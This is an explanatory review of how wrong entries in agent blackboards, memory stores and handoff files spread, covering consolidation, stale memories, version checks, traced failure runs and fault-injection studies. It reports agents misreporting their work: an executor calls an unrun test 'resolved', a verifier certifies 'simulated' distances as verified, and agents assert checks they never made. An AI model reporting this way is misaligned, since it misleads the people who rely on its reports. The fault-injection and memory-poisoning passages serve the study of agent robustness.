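# Corrupted shared state in AI agent systems: wrong entries in blackboards, shared memory and intermediate files

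## Shared state in agent systems and how it goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads information, chooses an action, uses a tool such as a search engine or a database, and sees the result before choosing again. The model can read only a limited amount of text in one call (the context window), and it keeps nothing for the next call except what the surrounding software feeds back in. For long jobs, agents therefore store plans, notes, summaries, memories and data files outside the model, where later steps, other agents and other users read them. Shared state is this stored material, which outlasts the model call that produced it. An entry is one item of shared state, such as a line in a plan, a memory record, a summary bullet or a table in a file.

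Benign corruption covers any entry that is false, malformed, incomplete, out of date or missing its qualifications because of honest error. For example, a model may misread a tool's output, a summary may omit a condition, or a stored job title may go out of date when the user changes jobs. In memory poisoning, by contrast, an attacker plants an entry to steer the agent later.

### From writing an entry to acting on it

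Shared state moves through a cycle. An agent writes an entry, and a file system or database stores it. Later, a retrieval mechanism selects the entry by file path or similarity of meaning and copies its text into the context window. The model reads it along with everything else there, and the agent acts, often by writing a new entry. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) add a validation stage between writing and use, which they call "the missing gate". They also add stages after the action for updating, forgetting, auditing and rollback (restoring stored state to an earlier version). Most of the research they coded deals with accumulating and retrieving state, and much less with governing or recovering it.

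An agent adopts an entry when it uses the entry as a premise, not merely when it reads it. For example, an agent that repeats a database name from the plan in a status report has only read the entry, but it adopts the entry if it connects to that database. Many systems do not separate reading from adoption. *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity* (2026) uses the phrase "retrieval as adoption" for software that puts every retrieved memory into the prompt without assessing whether to trust it, and reports that wrong memories then mislead the model in roughly half of cases.

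A model may treat stored text as settled partly because storage removes the context around it. A remark in conversation comes with a speaker, a tone and some surrounding doubt. The stored version is usually one short declarative sentence, and the evidence behind it is no longer in the context window, so the model has no basis for working the matter out again. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, that consolidate stored material by rewriting it into shorter or more general statements. Both turned hedged remarks into unqualified claims.

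Kwon tested which feature of the wording mattered and found that the models responded much more to how confidently a claim was phrased than to its source. Kwon gave an access-control agent a false memory about a user, Alice, whose true clearance was "viewer". When the memory said "Alice's clearance is admin", each of the five models wrongly granted 81 percent of requests. The mix of requests determines that figure, so it does not measure how gullible each model is. Attributing the claim to an unnamed user barely reduced wrong grants on four of the five models. Changing the sentence to "Alice is probably an admin" cut them to zero on the two Claude models and to between 24 and 40 percent on the other three.

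The same thing happened without a planted falsehood. Kwon built sessions in which Alice had been an administrator but lost the role later, in a session that neither memory product received. Both products kept the unqualified statement that she was an administrator, and the agent wrongly granted 69 percent of requests with one product and 75 percent with the other. When the correction came within the same session, both products updated the record and the agent made no wrong grants. Each condition had only sixteen requests, in hand-built scenarios, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the percentages.

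Kwon also found that wrong grants fell to zero when the agent could consult a second source, a directory. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with that remedy. The study tested four small Qwen3 models, of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as booking a meeting room. When an outdated memory was the only information available, the models followed it 92 to 100 percent of the time, as expected when they were forced to choose among three options. A more informative test included a current calendar entry for Room B and an old note for Room A in the same prompt. The three larger models ignored the plain old note. When the experimenters made the note look newer than the calendar entry, the 8-billion-parameter model followed it in 94 percent of cases, and in every case at the strongest setting.

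The jump came as soon as the note's date was one day later than the calendar's. The larger models were misled because they read the dates correctly. A date is part of an entry's provenance, the record of its writer, time and sources, which can itself be wrong. Software that stamps an old fact with the date of its latest rewriting would cause the same problem. Products run on far larger models than these, so the rates may not carry over.

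### Blackboards, shared memory and intermediate files

A blackboard is a common workspace through which agents cooperate by reading and posting entries instead of messaging each other. The design is decades older than language models. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II in the 1970s to answer spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Independent programs proposed syllables, words and phrases, and communicated only through the board. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, published by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues in 1980, describes every entry on the board as a hypothesis with a time span, a credibility rating from 0 to 100 and links to the hypotheses that supported it. The board held competing interpretations of the same stretch of sound, and a rating program ran immediately after any change.

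Hearsay-II's designers assumed from the start that most entries on its blackboard would be false. In their worked example, the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", the first pass posted 90 candidate words, of which 86 were wrong, and missed "any". The system found "any" later by predicting which words could follow "are" and checking them against the sound, but it scored only 65, while "Reddy" scored 85. A system that kept only the best-rated word would have been stuck with "are Reddy". Hearsay-II kept both, built "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" backward from the last word, and joined the two pieces when they met at "any". It then tried "Reddy" again, got as far as "are Reddy cited by", and found only a poorly matching word to continue with. The system interpreted 90 percent of its test sentences correctly.

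Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, rebuilt the blackboard with language models. In each of up to four rounds, a control unit picks which agents act. Each chosen agent receives the whole public board as its prompt and posts its output back to the board. The messages are prose and have no credibility ratings. Instead, other agents check them. A critic points out errors and makes the agents responsible think again. A conflict-resolver identifies agents whose messages contradict each other, and those agents discuss the conflict in a private space before each posts a new message. A cleaner deletes useless or redundant messages.

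Han and Zhang also ran a version in which the cleaner only marked redundant messages and left them on the board. Scores fell on all three test sets, from 85.17 to 84.38 percent on general knowledge (MMLU), from 54.04 to 53.53 on graduate-level science (GPQA) and from 72.6 to 71.0 on mathematics (MATH). The differences are small, and the one on GPQA comes to a single question, so the evidence for deleting over marking is suggestive at best. The conflict-resolver is more clearly limited, because it needs two messages that disagree. If no agent contradicts a false statement, the critic is the only check left.

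Shared memory keeps entries across sessions, often for several agents at once. Anthropic's product documentation, *Using agent memory*, describes memory stores that appear to the agent as a folder of text files. The agent starts each new session with an empty context window, but it can open the folder and find user preferences, project conventions and earlier mistakes. According to Anthropic's announcement of the feature, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, several agents can work on one store concurrently. A company might make an organization-wide store read-only but keep each user's store writable. A log shows which agent and session each memory came from.

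Agents use intermediate files to pass work along within a single job. In a coding setup that Anthropic describes, one agent breaks a product specification into a task list, and a coding agent implements the items one at a time and leaves files for the next session. ZenML, which keeps a database of deployed language-model systems, lists the files in Anthropic's design: a start-up script, a progress log named `claude-progress.txt`, and a feature list that expands the user's request into hundreds of testable requirements. The coding agent gets most of its information about earlier sessions from these files. If the log wrongly records a feature as finished, the agent has little reason to check that feature again in the next session.

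### Kinds of benign corruption

False content is the obvious kind of corruption, such as the progress log just mentioned or a plan that names the wrong database. Malformed structure means a program or a later agent cannot parse the entry, as when a feature list in JSON (a common text format for structured data) lacks a closing bracket. This is often the least dangerous kind, because the parser stops and somebody notices.

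Omissions are harder to notice. Ding and colleagues describe consolidation that deletes the exact identifier or date a later action needs, while the remaining summary still scores well on tests of general recall. Compaction, which replaces an agent's long working history with a shorter version, carries the same risk.

Either a shared entry or an agent's copy of it can be stale. Alice's clearance was a stale entry because it was true when written but later became false. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues that many failures of multi-agent systems are really concurrency problems, gives an example in which the file is correct but an agent's copy is stale. Agent A reads the network addresses in `config.yaml` and starts writing code against them. Agent B updates the file while A is still working, so A's finished code calls addresses that no longer apply, even though both agents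 did their own jobs correctly.

An entry can also lose its scope, meaning that it is true only within limits it no longer states. One of the sample memories in Anthropic's documentation reads "Always use tabs, not spaces." If a user had said that about a single old repository, the entry would record the preference accurately, but the agent would be wrong to apply it anywhere else. Ding and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent distills a skill from one successful run and replays it in a situation where the skill does not fit.

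A lost update requires two writers. Yang and colleagues describe two agents that read the same version of `utils.py`. One speeds up a function and the other fixes a bug in a different function. Each writes back the whole file, so the later write, which contains the speedup, erases the bug fix. The resulting file looks normal, neither agent gets an error message, and the agent that fixed the bug may go on to record the fix as done.

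### What a version check can stop

Database engineers have dealt with lost updates for decades, and agent products have begun to borrow their methods because they run agents in parallel. *CoAgent* (2026) lists Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor among the products that do this, and Kimi Agent Swarm coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job.

Anthropic's memory stores do this check with a content hash, a short code that is computed from a text and changes whenever the text does. Suppose agents A and B both read a memory whose hash is `h1`. A writes its change, and the hash becomes `h2`. B then submits its own change on the condition that the stored hash is still `h1`. Because the hash is now `h2`, the store rejects the write, and B has to read the new text, add its change to it and try again, which preserves both changes. The condition is optional, and a program that updates a memory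 through the interface without it is not protected.

This approach is optimistic, meaning that every agent proceeds and the system checks for conflicts at the end. The alternative is a lock, which makes other agents wait until the first has finished. Yang and colleagues point out that both waste more time when the agents are language models. Tool calls take milliseconds, but a model may reason for seconds or minutes, so a lock held during reasoning stalls the other agents, and a refused write can discard minutes of computation. Using neither can also hurt performance. They cite a coding system, CAID, that scored 63.3 percent when each agent worked in an isolated copy with checks at merging, but 55.5 percent when the agents shared a workspace. A single agent scored 57.2 percent, which was also higher than the shared workspace result.

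A check on the entry being written also misses changes to entries the agent only read. In the `config.yaml` case, agent A writes its code to a different file, which nobody else has touched, so the hash matches and the write succeeds. To catch the error, the system would have to record everything A read and check all of it again before the write. This would raise many false alarms, since most overlaps are harmless. *CoAgent* gives the example of a colleague adding a line to a log that the agent had scanned earlier.

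A version check cannot catch false statements, because it only compares the version an agent read with the version now in the store. An agent can read the latest plan, misremember the database name, write the wrong one back, and still pass the check.

*PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and Wang, 2026) describes a system with stricter checking, in which agents never edit the shared state directly. Each agent proposes a small edit, and a conventional program checks that the edit is well formed, that the agent may write to that field, and that the resulting state would still fit a schema, a formal description of which fields exist and what type of value each may hold. An agent can also require that a field still has the value it saw, which guards against edits based on outdated information. The program commits the edit and logs which agent made it only after these checks pass.

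Zhang and colleagues tested this by fault injection, which means deliberately inserting known errors and, in its fullest form, comparing the faulty run with a matched clean run. They inserted 200 faults of each type into PatchBoard and two simpler blackboards.

| Share of injected faults that got through | Plain blackboard | Structured JSON blackboard | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | 81% | 23% | 0% |
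| Write to a field the agent may not change | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |

Checking removed all the structural faults. It also reduced the number of false claims accepted, but 43 percent still got in because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, a claim can fit the schema and still be false. None of the injected faults was a stale write, so the experiment does not show how well the stale-view condition works in practice.

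Version histories let developers repair a wrong entry after it has been written. Anthropic's stores keep every change as a separate version for at least 30 days, and a developer can roll back by fetching an old version and writing it in again. This repairs only that entry, and anything other agents derived from it stays as it was unless someone has kept the lineage, the provenance links showing which entries came from which.

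### Persistence and reach

Two quantities describe how much damage a wrong entry does. Persistence is how long the entry, or its influence, remains. Reach is how many later steps, entries, agents or users rely on it. An entry can be high in one and low in the other. An error in a file nobody opens may persist for a year and reach nothing, while a wrong line at the top of a plan may spoil every step taken during the ten minutes it is there.

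Take a plan file in which a planning agent has written that customer records are in the database `crm_old`, when the live one is `crm_live`. Suppose that each later step reads the line with probability *r*, and that a step which has read it adopts it with probability *a*. After each step, there is a probability *c* that somebody notices and repairs the line. A step that runs while the error is still there is contaminated with probability *ra*. The first step certainly meets the error, the second meets it with probability 1 − *c*, the third with probability (1 − *c*)², and so on, which adds up to an average of 1/*c* steps. The expected number of contaminated steps is therefore

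*ra* × 1/*c* = *ra*/*c*.

With *r* = 0.5, *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.1, the line survives for ten steps on average and contaminates 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 4 of them. Halving the rate of adoption or doubling the rate of repair reduces that to 2. The number varies widely between runs, and in about 13 percent of them somebody fixes the line before it contaminates anything. The expected number is also lower in a short job, at about 3.5 over twenty steps.

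These numbers are illustrative and were not measured in a real system. The formula assumes three constant probabilities and independent steps, and neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. An error may look better supported after several steps have used it, which would raise *a* and lower *c*. The formula also omits copies of the error made elsewhere. If one of the four contaminated steps writes `crm_old` into a nightly export script, correcting the plan doesn't change the script, which will keep exporting from the wrong database until someone finds the error there separately.

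## Ninety-five failed runs traced back to the first error

Few measurements could replace the invented probabilities in the `crm_old` example, because most studies of failed agents record how a run went wrong at the end and not where the error came in. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced each of 95 failed runs back to its first error. These errors arose in ordinary work, without injected faults.

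### Where the runs came from

Eighty-eight of the runs come from Who&When, a public corpus of 184 failures by teams of language-model agents. For each failure, human annotators named the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error that, if corrected, would have let the run succeed. The other seven come from MAD, a larger collection that covers several agent systems.

Magentic-One, a Microsoft system, produced 29 of the Who&When runs in the study. *Magentic-One* (2024) describes an Orchestrator agent that writes a plan, revises it as the work goes on, and hands tasks to agents that browse the web, read files or run code. The Magentic-One runs are long, sometimes well over a hundred steps. The other 59 are much shorter and come from CaptainAgent, in which a manager describes the task to a group of agents.

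### Telling the origin from the symptom

The study used a language model as its annotator. Following a written protocol, the model read every run in full and recorded the origin (the step where the error entered), the symptom (the step where the failure became visible) and the path between them. Suppose a planner writes the wrong year into a plan at step 4, and a web agent returns a wrong figure at step 30 because it searched for that year. The origin is step 4, the symptom is step 30, and the distance is 26 steps. Labeling only the web agent as the source of the failure would overlook the wrong year in the plan.

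The annotator also recorded which kind of state the error corrupted first. Task and knowledge state covers plans, fact sheets and beliefs about what a web page showed. Coordination state covers what agents hand to each other, such as task descriptions, and interface state covers what passes between agents and their tools. The remaining categories are the external environment, the model and its hardware, and human or organizational state.

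Wang and colleagues illustrate this record with a published run of HyperAgent, a coding system in which a planner directs a navigator, an editor and an executor. The task was to fix a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, where a slider blocked input to other controls.

1. After the code change, the executor writes and runs a test script.
2. The script opens an interactive window, and its only output is a message about fonts.
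3. The executor notes that somebody has to operate the plot by hand.
4. Its report to the planner lists the steps for doing so, concludes that the problem "has been resolved", and ends with "The above output is just an example".
5. The planner thanks the executor for the results, states that the solution "has been tested", and ends the task.

The error starts in the report in step 4, which mixes a real observation (the font message) with an imagined one. The planner then drops the caveat, and the run ends with a record of a test that never took place. The patch may have been right, but nobody had checked it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the planner should accept "tested" only when it comes with a link to an execution record that the planner reads directly.

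### Early errors and uneven delays

The first error corrupted task or knowledge state in 71 of the 95 runs, coordination state in 11, interface state in 10, the environment in 2 and the model in 1. Task or knowledge state is a broader category than shared state, since it includes beliefs that only one agent held at the time. In 85 runs the error spread to at least one other kind of state, typically when an agent formed a wrong belief, sent it to another agent, and one of them acted on it.

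In the Who&When runs, the error originated a median of 18% of the way through, or around step 9 of a 50-step run. The symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, but the mean delay was 17.9 steps and the longest was 126.

A mean three times the median indicates that a minority of very long delays pulls the average up. Much of the variation comes from the difference between the two systems. The median distance was 5 steps for CaptainAgent and 18 for Magentic-One. If the CaptainAgent runs also averaged about 5 steps, the Magentic-One runs must have averaged about 44 to produce the overall mean. Someone who debugs a failure by reading back five steps would reach the first error in about half of these runs, but might have to read most of the log in the others.

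The number of steps between the first error and the visible symptom also seems to depend on the kind of error. In 40 of the 95 runs, the first error was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In another 25 it was a fabrication, in which an agent asserted a fact or a check it had never obtained, or passed a placeholder such as `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` to a tool. In 10 runs an agent misread or dropped an observation. The median distance to the symptom was 5 steps for fabrications and 8.5 for misread observations. Wang and colleagues explain that other agents usually accept and report a fabricated fact within a few turns.

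That comparison is weak evidence. It includes only ten misread observations, and the study's percentages imply that about 23 of the 25 fabrications happened in CaptainAgent, where errors of any kind had fewer steps to spread through. A fair test would compare the two kinds of error within one system.

The traced origin matches the human label in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs. In 37 runs it is earlier, by a median of 3 steps, usually because a plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption and the labelled step acted on it. In the other 11 runs it is later, usually because the agents repaired the labelled error and a different error caused the failure.

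### Evidence that agents did not use

In about 90 percent of the Magentic-One runs, a tool result, a message or other evidence contradicted the error before the symptom appeared, compared with 64 percent of the CaptainAgent runs. Longer runs collect more observations, which may account for part of the difference.

Across the whole sample, 68 runs contained such evidence, and in 32 of them it was already there when the error entered. Agents rarely lacked access to the evidence, but they acted on it in only 7 runs. In 41 runs it was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

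Noticing a problem did not lead to a repair either. An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and there was some response in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. None of the responses fully removed the wrong state, and only 4 removed part of it. Magentic-One's Orchestrator often detected loops correctly using its progress ledger, but the replanning that followed changed the next action without changing the belief behind the loop, and the loop returned in another form.

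### Controls that could have reached the errors

For each run, the annotator judged which controls could have observed the error and reached it, and which one was the most direct.

| Control | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Task requirements fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
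| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| Provenance on stored facts | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 | 0 |

An independent judge has the widest coverage, which is expected given how much evidence goes unused. Provenance is most often the direct remedy, mainly because a rule against storing unsourced claims would have rejected the fabrications. The rule would do less against a misread web page, because the claim has a real source and someone still has to check the claim against it.

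The annotator almost never counted checkpoints as a control that reached the error, probably because a checkpoint does not detect errors. Restoring an agent's own state to just before the error's origin would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions again. In the last four, the error had spread into shared state that a local restore does not change.

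Wang and colleagues did not rerun any of the failures with these controls in place. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with Magentic-One. They collected new failures on Who&When's tasks, edited the Orchestrator's plan or instructions at a suspected error, and let the system continue. About 18 percent of the edited runs succeeded. Two methods that gave feedback only after the final answer fixed none of 26 failures from GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants.

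These results support repairing the plan where it went wrong, but 18 percent probably overstates how well the method works, since the program that proposed the edits had the correct answer. It is also far below the 74 percent of runs that an independent judge could supposedly have reached. Many of the edits were not properly tested because the agents could not carry out the new instruction. In one case, the web agent had no way to jump to the bottom of a page.

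### How much weight the numbers can bear

A language model judged where each failure originated, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how well people would agree with its judgements. They expect that a human check could change some of the error-type labels. Other language models have done poorly on a related task. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a GPT-4o judge found the human-labelled step in 17 percent of Who&When's hand-crafted runs, which include those from Magentic-One, and in 30 percent of the rest.

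People also find it hard to identify the failure step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced annotators labelled this step in a similar corpus. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Ma and colleagues rechecked 29 of Who&When's labels, they considered 14 uncertain.

One of those 14 is a 93-step Magentic-One run whose task was to find a picture in a NASA archive. The human label places the error at step 32, where the web agent failed to scroll to the bottom of a page as instructed. But the Orchestrator then tried a calendar, and around step 53 it told the web agent to click a control that did not exist. The web agent clicked something unrelated, and two more attempts followed. Each strategy failed at its own point, so the run probably has no single first error.

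This run ended at step 92 because the model provider's content filter rejected a request. Wang and colleagues found such crashes in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs, and in 25 of those the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The corpus attributes each of these failures to an agent, most often the web surfer. A crash also makes it impossible to know whether the agents would have corrected their error later.

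Another limitation is that many of these agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models make different mistakes and probably fewer of them, so the percentages may not carry over. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) manually annotated 1,794 coding runs by seven frontier models and found some support for the general pattern. Failures in those runs also typically began within the first few steps, came mostly from mistaken beliefs, and often stayed hidden until recovery was no longer possible.

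The biggest limitation is that all 95 runs failed. If agents make an early error in a thousand runs and repair it in 900, a sample of failures contains only the other hundred. Runs in which an agent removed the wrong state would often have succeeded and been left out of the sample, which partly explains the finding that no response removed it. In terms of the earlier formula, either *c*, the chance of repair at each step, was close to zero in these runs, or the agents were unlucky. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Diagnosing with Insights* that stronger agents may repair early errors themselves, which would make failures even less representative of the errors agents make.

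Even the early origins may partly reflect this selection, because an error near the start has more time to do damage. Errors can also lengthen a run, which makes their origin look earlier relative to the whole. An error at step 8 of a 20-step run is 40% of the way through, but if it sends the agents into a loop until step 100, it is only 8% of the way through.

Fault injection can show where an error began. *ReCast* (2026) describes a later corpus, Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. The corpus includes only runs that the inserted error caused to fail, so it leaves out errors that agents repaired.

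## Faults injected into a shared message pool and a shared workspace

Fault injection can also show how often agents repair an error, if the experimenters keep every run, not only the failures. Two studies did this with agents that cooperate through shared state. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counted how many tasks a system could still solve under each of 15 kinds of fault. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) compared each faulty run with a clean one, event by event.

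### MetaGPT's message pool

One of the systems Jia and colleagues tested is MetaGPT, which writes software with agents in five roles. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) describe the sequence in *MetaGPT*. A product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, and an architect turns that into a design with file lists and interfaces. A project manager divides the design into tasks, an engineer writes the code, and a quality-assurance engineer tests it.

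The agents publish documents to a shared message pool, where any agent can look them up, instead of chatting with each other. Each role subscribes to the kinds of message it needs and starts work only after those messages arrive. The engineer also runs its own code. If the code fails, the engineer compares it with the requirements and the design and tries again, up to three times.

The pool resembles a blackboard, but the order of work is fixed, so every later role builds on what the architect wrote. This can cause errors even when no fault is injected. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) used an early version of MetaGPT for comparison and reports that files ended up where the architect's design had put them rather than where the task required them.

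### How MAS-FIRE injects faults

Jia and colleagues injected faults in three ways. Prompt modification changes an agent's instructions or the user's request before work begins, for example by telling one agent to accept everything another agent writes. Response rewriting intercepts an agent's output and alters it before anyone else receives it. Message routing manipulation duplicates a message, sends it back to its author or delivers it to the wrong agents, without changing its text.

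Response rewriting comes closest to benign corruption of shared state, because the altered text reaches the other agents as if a colleague had written it. When the change has to make sense in context, a second model, GPT-5-mini, writes it. Three of these faults matter most here:

- Critical information loss removes a constraint, a parameter or some context from a plan.
- Hallucination replaces a correct fact with a plausible false one, invents a reasoning step, or deletes a qualifier such as "likely". The memory products in Kwon's tests did the last of these by themselves.
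- An inexecutable plan contains steps that nobody can carry out, such as two tasks that each wait for the other, or a call to a tool that does not exist.

The robustness score for a fault is the share of normally solved tasks that the system still solves when the fault is present:

robustness score = tasks solved under the fault / tasks solved without it.

With no faults injected, MetaGPT running on the model DeepSeek-V3 solved 146 of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval test set (89 percent). With hallucinated content injected, it solved 34 of those 146, a score of about 23 percent. The score excludes the other 18 problems because MetaGPT failed them even without faults.

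The robustness score can overstate a fault's effect when a system's results vary from run to run. Jia and colleagues ran each task once, so some of the "normally solved" tasks may have been solved by luck. Suppose a system solves 100 tasks but would solve only 85 of them in a second run without faults. If its robustness score is 80 percent, the fault caused only about 5 of the 20 failures. MetaGPT solved nearly all of its problems, so luck could have had little effect on its score. The correction could be large for Camel, another system in the study, which solved only 33 to 38 percent of its tasks without faults.

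### Missing information and wrong information

Jia and colleagues tested Camel on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Camel has one agent that gives instructions and one that carries them out, with no shared message pool. When critical information was removed, Camel still solved about 67 percent of the tasks it normally solves, and MetaGPT still solved over 90 percent of its own. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to MetaGPT's message pool, where a later agent that lacks a detail can find it in an earlier message.

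MetaGPT did much worse when the content was wrong. With hallucinated content, it still completed 45 percent of its tasks on GPT-5 and 23 percent on DeepSeek-V3. With unworkable plans, it still completed 56 percent on GPT-5 and 44 percent on DeepSeek-V3.

A user might ask for a function that averages a list of scores and skips missing values. If the architect's design omits the rule about missing values, the engineer can still find it in the requirements document. If the design says "treat missing values as zero", the pool contains two conflicting instructions, and the engineer has to notice the conflict and decide which document to follow. Because the design came later and is more specific, the engineer could easily mistake the error for a deliberate refinement.

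GPT-5 performed better partly because it compared what it received with the original task. MetaGPT's built-in checks and retries responded to the hallucination in 42 percent of tasks with GPT-5, but in only 5.5 percent with DeepSeek-V3.

Other evidence also suggests that a bad plan can be worse than none. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent under eight variations of its plan. The standard plan helped. Without a plan, the agent fell back on habits from training, but it still performed better than it did with a subpar plan.

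These results give limited support to the claim that a pool restores missing information more readily than it corrects wrong information. The comparison between MetaGPT and Camel is weak evidence because the systems have different structures and do different tasks (MetaGPT writes short programs and Camel shops), and Camel's score, unlike MetaGPT's, may suffer from bad luck on the second run. A proper test would run MetaGPT with and without its pool on the same problems. The comparison between faults within MetaGPT is better evidence because the problems and the pool stay the same. However, rewriting a fact may be more damaging in itself than deleting one, and the experiment doesn't control for that difference.

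The third system, Table-Critic, answers questions about tables. A judge agent examines each answer and sends faulty ones back for another attempt. When given unworkable plans, the system still solved over 89 percent of the tasks it had solved without the fault. Checking presumably works well here because the judge can still consult the table.

The judge also has to disagree with the answering agent when that agent is wrong. Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally, then put errors into that agent's reasoning. Table-Critic's score fell to 6 percent with GPT-5 but only to 71 percent with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 followed the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and challenged the errors. The instruction is artificial, but a real prompt could contain a milder version, such as describing the planner's output as "approved".

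### Lost and altered messages on the same tasks

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the matched comparison that MAS-FIRE lacks, though it tests messages rather than a shared pool. The study ran the same 100 tasks with agents arranged in different ways. In the sequential arrangement, a worker sends its evidence to a verifier, which passes it to the agent that makes the final decision. In the flat arrangement, the worker also sends a copy directly to the deciding agent. The relevant faults affect only the message to the verifier, so the direct copy stays intact.

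The extra route raised the success rate over the sequential arrangement by 66.5 percentage points when the message to the verifier never arrived, and by 42.3 points when it arrived with altered content. Each comparison used the same tasks and models on both sides, so these results are better evidence than the difference between MetaGPT and Camel. An altered message may leave the deciding agent with two versions of the evidence and no obvious way to choose between them, whereas a lost message leaves it with only one.

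The extra route made almost no difference (less than 0.7 points) when the fault occurred before the worker had produced its evidence, because both routes then carried the same damaged evidence. A message pool has the same limit, since a false entry still has only one source even if twenty agents read it and repeat it to each other.

Zhou and colleagues also found that whether missing or altered content caused more failures depended on the task. In one condition, they removed some required fields from a message and left the rest readable. On software-repair tasks in the flat arrangement, this made every run fail, while altered content made only 3.1 percent fail. On shopping tasks, 53.0 percent of runs failed after a removal and 99.6 percent after an alteration.

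The grading explains part of this. On some tasks, a run had to deliver the expected evidence as well as the right answer, and Zhou and colleagues describe a failed run whose answer was correct. The kind of gap also matters. Among failures from partly missing content, 76.2 percent gave no immediate sign of trouble, whereas there was always a sign when the worker's evidence message failed to arrive at all. Agents can fill a gap only if they notice it, and a message may look complete even with three fields missing.

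So shared state helps agents recover missing information only when something prompts them to look for it. MetaGPT provides such prompts, since a role waits until its documents arrive and the engineer rereads the requirements when its code fails. But an agent gets no such prompt if it receives a plausible but shortened plan and its code runs without errors.

### Following one badly read table

A robustness score does not show whether agents ignored a false entry or adopted it and later repaired the damage. To find out, Mazhar and colleagues examined what happened during the runs. In their example, the job is to analyze quarterly revenue and find which division grew fastest.

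A program that reads the revenue table misidentifies some merged header cells, so later queries take values from the wrong columns and produce impossible growth figures. The planner proposes other readings of the table, tries different parser settings and orders cross-checks, so a job that should take three steps takes nine. In one of the measured runs, stray symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells likewise increased the number of steps from three to nine, but the run still reached the same answer as the clean run.

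The experiment used 32 tasks with attached files from GAIA, which Ma and colleagues also used. Specialist agents for spreadsheets, documents, images, audio, calculation and fact-checking read entries from a shared workspace and write their results to it. A coordinator, also a language model, looks at the workspace and picks the next agent.

Mazhar and colleagues mostly altered the extracted version of a file, such as the parsed table, and left the original unchanged. Agents usually work from such extracts, and errors in reading a file are more common than errors in the file itself. The alterations included swapped columns, changed units, missing sections, misread characters and blurred images. Three models produced 614 pairs of runs, each with one clean run and one faulty run that used the same roles, prompts, tools and random seeds.

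#### Edit distance and the first divergence point

A trace is the ordered log of what happened in a run. Mazhar and colleagues reduce each event to a short signature that records, for example, which agent the coordinator chose or which tool ran and whether it succeeded. They leave out the wording and the data. The edit distance between two traces is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of signatures into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer trace gives a normalized distance between 0, for identical paths, and 1, for completely different ones:

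normalized distance = edit distance / length of the longer trace.

For the revenue job, suppose the traces look like this:

- Clean run: parse table, compute growth, write answer.
- Faulty run: parse table, check headers, run Python, check headers, run Python, check headers, compute growth, check facts, write answer.

The faulty run contains all three events from the clean run in the same order, plus six others. Six insertions turn the clean trace into the faulty one, so the edit distance is 6 and the normalized distance is 6/9, or about 0.67.

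The first divergence point is the earliest event at which the aligned traces differ. Here it is event 2, where the clean run computes growth and the faulty run checks headers, 2/9 (22 percent) of the way through the faulty run. The error entered one event earlier, when the parser misread the table. The divergence point therefore marks the first visible effect on the path, and someone still has to trace it back to the origin.

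The point at which a run changes path hints at where to look for the fault. Mazhar and colleagues found that damage that keeps agents from reading a file properly tends to change the path within the first 10 percent of a run. A slightly wrong number may be extracted without trouble and change nothing until an agent does arithmetic with it, more than 30 percent of the way through.

Language models do not repeat themselves exactly, so some divergence would occur without any fault. Five clean repeats on each of 20 tasks had a median distance of 0 from each other and a mean of 0.05, which is too small to explain the large divergences. This comparison covers only the paths, not the answers, so some of the changed answers may be ordinary variation.

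### Detours and silent errors

The same table can also be corrupted without changing the trace. Suppose division A's revenue rose 20 percent, from 100 million to 120 million dollars, and division B's rose 5 percent, from 200 million to 210 million. If the parser swaps the columns for the two years, A's revenue appears to have fallen by 17 percent and B's by only 5 percent, so the agents name B as the division with the highest growth. They still parse the table, compute growth and write the answer, as in the clean run, so the normalized distance is 0 and there is no divergence point.

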